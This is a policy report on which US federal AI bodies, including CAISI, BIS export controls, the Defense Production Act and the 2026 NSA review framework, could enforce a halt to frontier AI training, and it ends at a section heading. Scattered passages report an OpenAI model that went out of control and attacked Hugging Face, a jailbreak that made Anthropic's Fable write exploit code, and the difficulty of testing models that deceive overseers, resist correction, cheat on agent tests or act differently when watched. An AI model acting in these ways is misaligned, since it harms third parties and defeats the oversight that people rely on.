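# US federal AI institutions that survived the 2025 policy turn, and whether they could enforce a halt

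## What a halt would need from the US government, and what survived 2025

No US federal agency is responsible for licensing or stopping the development of artificial intelligence, and Congress has passed no law for that purpose. The government does have older institutions and powers that affect AI indirectly: a testing body and an export-control bureau in the Commerce Department, a Korean War statute for directing private industry, and some unfinished rules for tracking who uses large amounts of computing power. President Joe Biden's administration began using several of them for AI safety in 2023. Donald Trump's administration dropped that policy in 2025 in favour of faster AI development, but it kept most of the institutions and in 2026 began using some of them on AI companies.

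A later government that wanted to stop or slow AI would probably begin with repurposing, which means using an existing institution or legal power for a new aim. The most drastic option would be a halt, a government-enforced stop to training AI systems above some limit, at home or by international agreement. A slowdown would be an enforced delay or cap on AI development that falls short of a stop.

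### The technology

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, as the Center for American Progress points out in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The think tank considers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the clear leaders, with Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also building frontier models in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI building them in China. A purely domestic halt would therefore have to bind a handful of large companies, at least at first.

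Developers train a model using software that processes enormous amounts of text and other data. The software gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called model weights, to improve its output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and a copy fits on a few ordinary storage drives.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for the main stage of training is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the data. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

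AI chips are processors that perform very many of these operations in parallel, and developers link thousands of them in data centres. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 20,000 of them would finish the run above in about 87 days. A regulator trying to find such a run can therefore look for a large building full of scarce equipment that draws a great deal of power for months.

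Compute also appeals to regulators because a company can estimate it before a training run begins, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes compute thresholds as a proxy for capability that the Biden administration used in its 2023 executive order on AI and in a later export rule. The proxy is rough, and a fixed limit lets through stronger models every year because developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same number of operations.

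### Four things a government might stop

People who call for "stopping AI" can mean quite different interventions.

If a government blocks a model's release, the public cannot use the model, but the developer still holds the weights and can keep running the model in-house, including to help build its successor.

A halt might take a model offline after customers have begun to rely on it. This can work while the weights are only on servers the developer controls. Once the developer has published the weights, anyone may have a copy, and no single company can switch the model off.

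It might stop a training run, which is what a halt requires. Officials would have to know about the run and act before it finished, with no completed model to examine.

The government might instead limit the growth of computing capacity by withholding chips, building permits or grid connections. This would be the easiest of the four options to observe, because data centres take a long time to build and are hard to hide. It would take time to work, though, and on its own would only slow AI development, because companies could keep training on the chips they already own.

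The choice matters because a government can be quite active on releases while the frontier advances at full speed behind the companies' doors.

### Five jobs

To enforce a stop to training, somebody would have to do each of the following.

- Knowing who is training what. Officials need to know which companies hold enough chips for a very large run, where the chips are and what they are doing. Developers could report this, cloud companies could report on their customers, or inspectors could check on site.
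- Judging which systems count. Somebody has to set the limit, by compute, by tested capability or by both, and rule on the borderline cases.
- Ordering a stop. An official needs legal power to tell a company to end a run, and penalties that outweigh the commercial value of carrying on.
- Keeping rivals abroad from racing ahead. If only companies in the United States stop, foreign developers can overtake them, and American companies can move their own runs overseas. The remedies are export controls, pressure on allies and, most ambitiously, an agreement that each side can verify.
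- Sustaining the order in court and over time. Companies with billions of dollars at stake would sue. The order would have to survive that, and then survive elections.

Failure at one of these jobs tends to undermine the others. Without good information, a regulator cannot tell a company that is complying from one that has split a large training run across several sites. If nothing restrained foreign developers, a halt would lose support at home as they caught up. A company that expected a court to strike the order down within months would have good reason to keep its chips and staff ready to resume.

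### The turn of 2025

Biden's main instrument for AI policy was Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. Trump did so within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 rescinded orders and memoranda, most of them on subjects such as climate and diversity. The rescission also cancelled the presidential instruction to require reports on the largest training runs.

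Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave senior officials 180 days to write an action plan for doing so. Trump also told those officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy.

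A standard clause near the end of the order leaves intact any authority Congress has granted to a department, which explains much of what survived. Trump could cancel his predecessor's instructions on his own, but he could not repeal the statutes behind export controls or industrial mobilisation, which are the strongest powers against a company.

In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era set of worldwide limits on exports of advanced chips and model weights. BIS did not loosen all its controls at once, and its announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), gave industry new warnings about Huawei's AI chips, the use of American chips to train Chinese models, and smuggling through third parties.

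On 3 June 2025, the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body for advanced models, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented the change as an end to the use of national security as a pretext for regulation. The institute's duties changed less than this rhetoric suggested. CAISI would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the department's measurement and standards agency.

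One of CAISI's new duties, representing the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, would be hard to reconcile with an international halt. Still, supporters of the old institute were relieved. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name, and told lawmakers that the remaining challenge was giving it "sufficient resources and authority", as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

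*Winning the Race*, the action plan released on 23 July 2025, is mostly about growth (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents). It proposes faster permits for data centres and federal land to build them on. It also proposes a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations and past orders, so that none unduly burden AI companies. The plan describes the decision of whether and how to release a model as "fundamentally up to the developer".

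But the AI Action Plan also gave work to the bodies a halt would need. It put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with developers, and urged agencies to recruit leading AI researchers to help. It asked the Commerce Department to explore location checks on advanced chips, monitor more closely for diversion, and write new controls on the components of chipmaking machines, where the United States and its allies hold several near-monopolies. It also called for the Pentagon to arrange priority access to private computing in a national emergency. These agreements were meant to secure more AI in wartime, but they would also help officials learn who owns the computing capacity and how to claim it.

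In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI welcomed the plan's evaluation proposals but warned that its value would depend on how agencies carried it out. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted 103 recommendations and found a completed public output for seven, partial implementation of 54 and work in progress on nine. Its auditors could not verify anything about the other 33 from public records.

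Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan, covering ideological neutrality in the models that agencies buy, faster construction of data centres, and exports of American AI, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). He also used the data-centre order to revoke Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

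By December the administration had turned to state AI laws. In Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump described Biden's AI order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". Trump's order set up a process for identifying state laws to challenge, and in January 2026 the Justice Department formed a task force to fight them in court.

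### What was left

The two Biden orders, on AI safety and on AI infrastructure, have been revoked. The testing institute has a new name and, at least on paper, a larger role than it had in early 2025. The status of the other holdovers is less straightforward.

The AI Diffusion Rule has been idle since May 2025. BIS promised to formally rescind and replace it, but withdrew a final rule from White House review in March 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026).

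A proposed rule requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers has been stalled for longer. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) dates the proposal to January 2024, and the Commerce Department had not finalised it by March 2025. The rule would also require cloud companies to tell the department when a foreign customer might be training a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. The proposal still has part of its legal basis. Gibson Dunn, in *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, traces it to Biden's AI order and to an order that Trump signed in the last days of his first term. Trump's order relies on a national emergency over cyberattacks that has been in force since 2015. In March 2025 he wrote to Congress that the emergency "remains in effect".

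The older export controls on chips survived 2025 most intact. Kirkland & Ellis (2025) advised clients that the rules from before the Diffusion Rule still applied. More than a year later, the Wilson Center found that the administration had made no major revisions to the Biden-era controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The enforcement guidance and the plan's ambitions can fairly be called stronger, but the rules themselves less so.

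The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the president direct private industry for national defense, survived with interruptions. Most of it expires unless Congress renews it. During a lapse in autumn 2025, agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that Congress later moved the expiry date to 30 September 2026. The administration was still invoking the Act after that date. CBS News's *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* covered a plan in October to spend DPA money on fuel refining.

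In June 2026 the same administration began to intervene in model releases, after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials that spring. On 2 June Trump signed an order that lets the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which systems count as "covered frontier models" and creates a voluntary government review before release (Klare 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, and on 26 June OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials reportedly finished the rules for the voluntary review in early August and declined to publish them. The Center for American Progress, a frequent critic of Trump, calls the result de facto licensing but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.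 All of these measures applied to a model's release or operation, and none halted a training run.

The table matches the surviving institutions to the five jobs. "Nobody" in the last row means that no federal body now does that job for training runs inside the United States, though an unused power might cover it.

| Institution or power | Knowing who is training what | Judging which systems count | Ordering a stop | Keeping rivals abroad from racing ahead | Sustaining the order |
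|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Learns what developers choose to share | Tests capability; cannot set a binding limit | No power | Assesses foreign models | No role |
| BIS export controls | See goods and technology that cross borders, few domestic runs | Can define controlled items by technical thresholds | Have reached release and operation, never a training run | The main US tool, through chips | Chip rules have outlasted one change of president |
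| Defense Production Act | Could support compulsory reports | No role | Might reach a run through the power to allocate facilities; untried | No direct role | Most powers expire unless Congress renews them |
| Cloud customer checks (2024 proposal) | Would cover foreign customers only | No role | No power | Would expose foreign use of US data centres | Not a final rule |
| NSA and the voluntary framework | See models that developers submit | Decide which models the framework covers | No formal power | No role | Rest on an executive order |
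| Who does the job now | Nobody | Nobody with binding authority | Nobody | BIS, in part | Nobody |

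## Testing models before release

CAISI is the federal government's main office for testing frontier models, but American developers work with it voluntarily. A company can decline to sign an agreement with CAISI, and no law requires a company that signs to act on the test results. The pre-release review framework that Trump ordered in June 2026 is also voluntary.

By late October 2026 the centre also had a new name, used as the title of its official web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The change followed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The page lists the same duties the centre had as CAISI, and one recent assessment still appears there under the old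 acronym.

### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI can test a model that a developer keeps on its own servers only with the developer's permission, given through a voluntary agreement. Its early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to their major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not provide for making the results public, and not every frontier developer had signed one. By May 2026 CAISI also had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, in the AI policy publication Transformer. CAISI can download models with published weights without asking, so it can test many Chinese models without an agreement.

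Evaluators prepare a set of questions or tasks, run the model on them and score the results, but the scores can mislead. In its cost estimate for CAISI's work, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, points out that a model's performance increasingly depends on its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. Evaluators therefore have to experiment to find the set-up that brings out the model's full ability. They also have to read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed only because the question was faulty. CAISI has also written on its research blog about the problem of cheating in tests of AI agents.

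A chemistry test released on 28 October 2026 illustrates what the work involves. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how the company Scale AI built the test, DualChem, under a February 2025 research agreement with the centre. The government chose the subject. Experts compiled 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Earlier tests had mostly used openly harmful requests, whereas these questions cover knowledge with both innocent and dangerous uses, such as how to synthesise a protein.

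Scale ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the models rated the risk high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

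Officials can use results like these to compare models and find weak safeguards, but the results do not establish the score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release or to follow with a larger one. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions itself.

After a test, CAISI gives feedback to the developer, which can fix weaknesses before release. It also works on evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. Until June 2026 it regularly published findings, including a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and another of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026.

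### Money and staff

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over 2025 and 2026, brought the 2026 total to about $15 million. The Institute for Progress puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing.

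The administration asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee hearing paper, gives the new total as $27 million, apparently because it leaves out about $1 million of routine adjustments. The request would also pay for 34 new AI posts. The administration sought this increase while proposing to cut NIST's laboratory funding from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

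The $28 million request is slightly more than the $26 million a year that the Institute for Progress estimates would support a minimal version of CAISI, able to run basic evaluations and track the main risks. The institute estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million to do everything the AI Action Plan assigned to it. The administration drew up its request before Anthropic released Mythos.

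CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has almost six times its funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. An Associated Press story from November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's. The ratios are compatible if Transformer used a CAISI budget of $15 million and the Associated Press used the $10 million appropriation, since both then imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The gap is wider in proportion to total government spending. The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain on that measure.

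The British institute also appears to get more out of its access. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 lists several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found, and Transformer reports the same of Anthropic's document for Mythos and its sister model Fable. Developers choose what to include in these documents, so CAISI may have found problems that they omitted. Transformer also describes the British institute as better connected within its own government than CAISI is. The British institute's chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the national cybersecurity agency. It has no regulatory powers, so much of its influence must come from others in government listening to it.

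Despite its weakness, CAISI has expert staff. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Many people in Washington consider its technical staff among the best in the government. Such people are hard to keep because AI companies pay far more, as the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in July. He hoped that specialists would come for "tours of duty" and agreed that CAISI needed more resources to attract them.

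### CAISI in 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of the centre in April. The White House removed Burns four days later, partly, according to Transformer, because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over that month and resigned in July. A Commerce Department official described Fall's appointment as temporary from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks but had not done so by early November.

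Without explanation, the Commerce Department in May removed the section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Nothing suggests that the agreements ended, and Transformer's sources say that testing continued. But outsiders lost an official account of who had agreed to what.

The more serious change came in June, when the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican like the president, criticized the instruction in a letter of 26 June, asking the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and to allow publication where possible. Budd argued that open findings help outside researchers, and that CAISI had warned American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models in its reports on DeepSeek. Members of Congress asked about the instruction again in August.

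The centre's official page does, however, list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the reported instruction. The administration may have exempted Chinese models or relaxed the policy later. Its 2027 request to Congress had included $5 million for researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models, the work it was now preventing.

CAISI also had little say in the year's biggest decisions about American models. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the Commerce Department used export controls to force it offline in June, and officials briefed Fall on the model's abilities. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks. CAISI had a similarly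 minor role when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

By November the White House had asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury findings that the industry dislikes. Others think the change could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and the effect on a halt would depend on the president. White House control of a testing body would be useful to a president who wanted to restrain AI, but it could also allow one who did not to keep the centre's warnings from Congress or the public.

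### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after the AI model Mythos caught much of the government unprepared that spring. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve had called bank chiefs to a hurried meeting about the model. According to the Institute for Progress, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids, hospitals and other essential systems, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

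*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the main roles to financial, defence and security officials. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is only one of several bodies they must consult.

| Task | Who leads | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Build classified cyber tests and design the voluntary framework | Treasury; the Defense Department, through the NSA; Homeland Security, through CISA | White House cyber and science advisers; the Commerce Department, through NIST |
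| Decide that a model is "covered" | NSA director | White House cyber and science advisers, CISA's director and other defence officials |
| Choose "trusted partners" for early access | Developers and the government together | The order names nobody else |
| Run a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA |

A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government then choose those partners together. The public release may come some time after this limited one. An earlier draft called for 90 days of government access instead of 30, according to Defense One's *Trump signs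 business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

Coverage depends on a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The order contains no compute threshold and no test for biological weapons or for a model's tendency to escape human control. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a wider shift from AI safety, in the sense of making models behave as people intend, towards protecting systems from attack. The Service also says the review could miss a dangerous model if developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the window is too short to find the problem. Collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would also make those systems a target for hackers.

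The agency is clearly qualified to judge models' hacking ability, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The organisation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. These centres already do secure work for the Defense Department and do not depend on AI developers for money.

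The NSA may also have a conflict of interest. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The NSA is thus one of several agencies that want to use the models it assesses. This need not bias its judgement of a particular model, but it makes the agency unlikely to push for a rule against building more capable ones.

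### A voluntary framework nobody can read

The finished framework was still secret when CBS News reported on it on 10 September and when Conner (2026) assessed it a month later in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, could not establish which models the framework covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect the British institute, whose findings have appeared in American developers' safety documents.

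Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test would help developers train for it and might help attackers. De Mooy (2026), an AI governance consultant, accepts this in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* but thinks officials could publish much more. Export controls are a precedent, since the government has for decades published technical limits, such as encryption key lengths, while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict before a training run ends whether the resulting model will face review. De Mooy also wants the review to have a fixed maximum length, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power to stop it.

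The best-documented case is OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 in June, before officials had finished the framework. OpenAI first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

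The restricted phase lasted about two weeks. By August roughly 100 organisations had access through the government's list, according to De Mooy, and nobody had published the criteria for joining it. De Mooy also notes that the episode left unclear when the 30-day clock starts, what would justify an extension and what happens when time runs out.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Section 3 of the order, which creates the framework, expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* repeats the point and presents the arrangement as cooperation with industry. That description was fair on the day of signing. Democratic congressman Don Beyer even criticised the order for leaving too much to the companies,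 according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

The Center for American Progress bases its opposite reading on two later events, the export controls on Anthropic's models and OpenAI's reluctant delay. It argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that together they gave the president control over the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It expects companies to take part because they have seen what can happen to one that falls out with the government. It also warns that such a system invites abuse, since a president could secretly hold back one company's model while letting a competitor's through.

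A company could still decline the review and release its model without breaking any rule in the order. An executive order cannot create new duties or penalties for private companies unless it rests on a power that Congress has already granted. De Mooy concludes that the government has no statutory authority to make developers hand over their models under this framework unless it invokes the Defense Production Act.

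Both sides are partly right. "Licensing" describes the practical pressure on developers fairly well, but it is wrong as a description of their legal obligations. The framework has no legal force, though the government can back it with other powers. The disclaimer limits only what Section 3 authorises, and the order includes the standard clause preserving agencies' statutory powers. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls against Anthropic without contradicting the order's wording, even if doing so went against its spirit. The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company could not sue on the basis of the disclaimer alone.

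In some ways companies would be better off under a licensing system. An applicant would normally know the criteria and the deadline, receive written reasons for a refusal and be able to appeal. De Mooy asks for all of these. Officials now have more discretion than a licensing agency would, but less ability to defend a decision if a company challenges it. This hardly matters for a brief delay, because a company expecting billions of dollars in revenue has little reason to sue over two weeks. It would have much more reason to sue if officials asked it to stop training.

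### Bills to write CAISI into law

No statute sets out CAISI's current responsibilities, so the commerce secretary could rename and redirect it in 2025, and a future secretary could close it or leave it without work. Several members of Congress want to put those responsibilities into law.

Republican congressman Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) had advanced further than any other proposal by the summer of 2026. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June. The bill would establish CAISI in law, authorise $20 million a year and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST or give it more powers. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects the bill would let CAISI do its current work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

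Congressman Obernolte thinks CAISI will eventually need close to $100 million a year. He offered an amendment for that amount at the committee's session but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the exact need, FedScoop reports. Transformer attributes the lower figure to House rules, which capped new funding for the centre at $20 million. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have supported the larger sum. Support for more funding grew in July, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools.

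Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a more ambitious bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million and move CAISI out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would also license private auditors of AI models. Frontier developers would have to hire one but could ignore its recommendations. The draft now has little chance of passing in this Congress because it would also override many state AI laws, and most Democrats oppose doing so. Its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

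Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Energy, Defense or State Department. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with warning about a profitable product. The Energy Department has national security laboratories and supercomputers, which would suit a testing body well. Any move would take time, and the centre would probably lose some staff.

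These bills would help with a halt by providing continuity. An administration would find it harder to abolish a body that Congress had established, and a stable budget would help keep its experts. But none of the three changes would let the body order a company to do anything about a dangerous model. Separate, more contentious bills would give the government power to block models.

### The Super Intelligence Force

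On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists among its members the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. None of these members comes from NIST. The group reports to Trump and Wiles.

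The task force is supposed to coordinate federal AI policy and consult companies, consumer groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. Its stated aims are to keep the United States in the lead and to protect Americans' interests. Trump did not give it a testing programme or any power over developers. A week earlier he had hosted AI executives at the White House and announced a voluntary accord under which their companies would largely police themselves. By early November the administration had not explained how it would check whether they did.

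In an emergency, a body with this membership could quickly move a decision to stop AI development through the government. Its chairman oversees the intelligence agencies, and officials who disagreed over Anthropic's models in June would have a regular place to settle such disputes. But it would have to rely on other bodies for both technical evidence and legal powers, and its stated aim of keeping America ahead suggests it would be reluctant to support a halt.

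### What the testers could contribute to a halt

If a later president wanted to ban dangerous training runs, these bodies would usually examine systems too late to identify which ones should not be trained. CAISI's agreements and the framework's 30-day review are both built around release, and by then the developer has done most of the training that a halt is meant to prevent.

The order lets developers ask about models still under development, but the company chooses whether and when to ask. The period of access is counted back from a planned release to trusted partners, and a model meant only for internal use has no such date. A developer could use such a model for months to help design a successor without any occasion to show it to the government. That is a large omission for anyone worried about AI systems speeding up AI research.

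A government could partly solve the timing problem by using tests of finished models as evidence about the next ones. For example, if CAISI found that the latest models could carry out major cyberattacks without human help, officials could cite that finding to forbid training runs above a set amount of compute until developers had shown that they could control such systems.

De Mooy recommends a similar combination for release reviews because compute alone is insufficient. Developers can make training more efficient, arrange a run to stay under the limit, or improve a finished model with further training that takes relatively little compute. The earlier example of a run on 20,000 chips would have fallen below the previous federal threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Testers would have to revise the limit repeatedly, and they would need access to partly trained models to catch abilities that emerged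 below it.

They would also need different tests. The framework measures hacking, and CAISI also tests for capabilities related to biological and chemical weapons. These cover some of the strongest reasons for a halt, but a government that feared losing control of AI would also want to know whether a model deceives its overseers, resists correction or can improve its own successors. A model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, which makes these traits harder to test than chemistry knowledge and limits the reassurance a clean result would give. A bad result would be more useful, since officials can act on a single well-documented failure without having measured everything else.

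CAISI is therefore better suited to providing evidence for a halt than to granting permission to continue. It has expert staff and experience with both American and Chinese models, and the 2027 budget request would noticeably expand it. With that funding and a legal right to see models during training, it could do much of the technical work of deciding where to set a limit. Without that right, its knowledge of American frontier models depends on companies that a halt would hurt. OpenAI's cooperation in June delayed its wider sales by about two weeks. A developer that expected its test results to end its next training run would have a strong reason to stop sharing its models.

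## Forcing a model offline with export controls: the Anthropic letter of June 2026

Unlike CAISI and the NSA, the Bureau of Industry and Security can impose binding requirements on a developer. On 12 June 2026, a letter from its parent department, the Department of Commerce, led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for every customer. This is the only time the federal government has taken a frontier model out of use. But the law behind the letter concerns sending technology to foreigners, so it is much better suited to stopping sales than to stopping training.

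### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos had fewer, and only a small number of organisations could use it, all of them in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

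Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to jailbreak Fable, or prompt it so that its safeguards fail. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. By Friday the government knew of their report.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. Bloomberg obtained a copy and described it in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties, set no end date and did not explain the danger. The restriction also covered the company's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable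 5* (2026).

The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, and it had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that later represented a customer suing over the order. By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone, while leaving its older models running.

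More time might not have solved the problem. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that people can sign up for an AI service with little more than an email address and fake their location with cheap software, and that location does not reveal nationality anyway. Even a company that checked passports could not stop an American customer from passing the model's answers to a foreigner.

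Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. Three days later, four House members from both parties, including Jay Obernolte, sent Lutnick a dozen questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what tests the order was based on, whether rival models had the same abilities, and who in the administration could decide to restore access.

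On 26 June Lutnick partly relented in a second letter, allowing more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos without a licence, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick did not mention Fable, which had more safeguards than Mythos, so Fable stayed offline.

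Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. According to his letter, the company committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic made more specific promises to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to provide computing power and staff for joint research.

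The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. As lawyers at the firm Spencer Fane point out, the letter sets no criteria for doing so and offers no hearing or appeal. None of the announced terms limits what Anthropic may train.

### Two accounts of the danger

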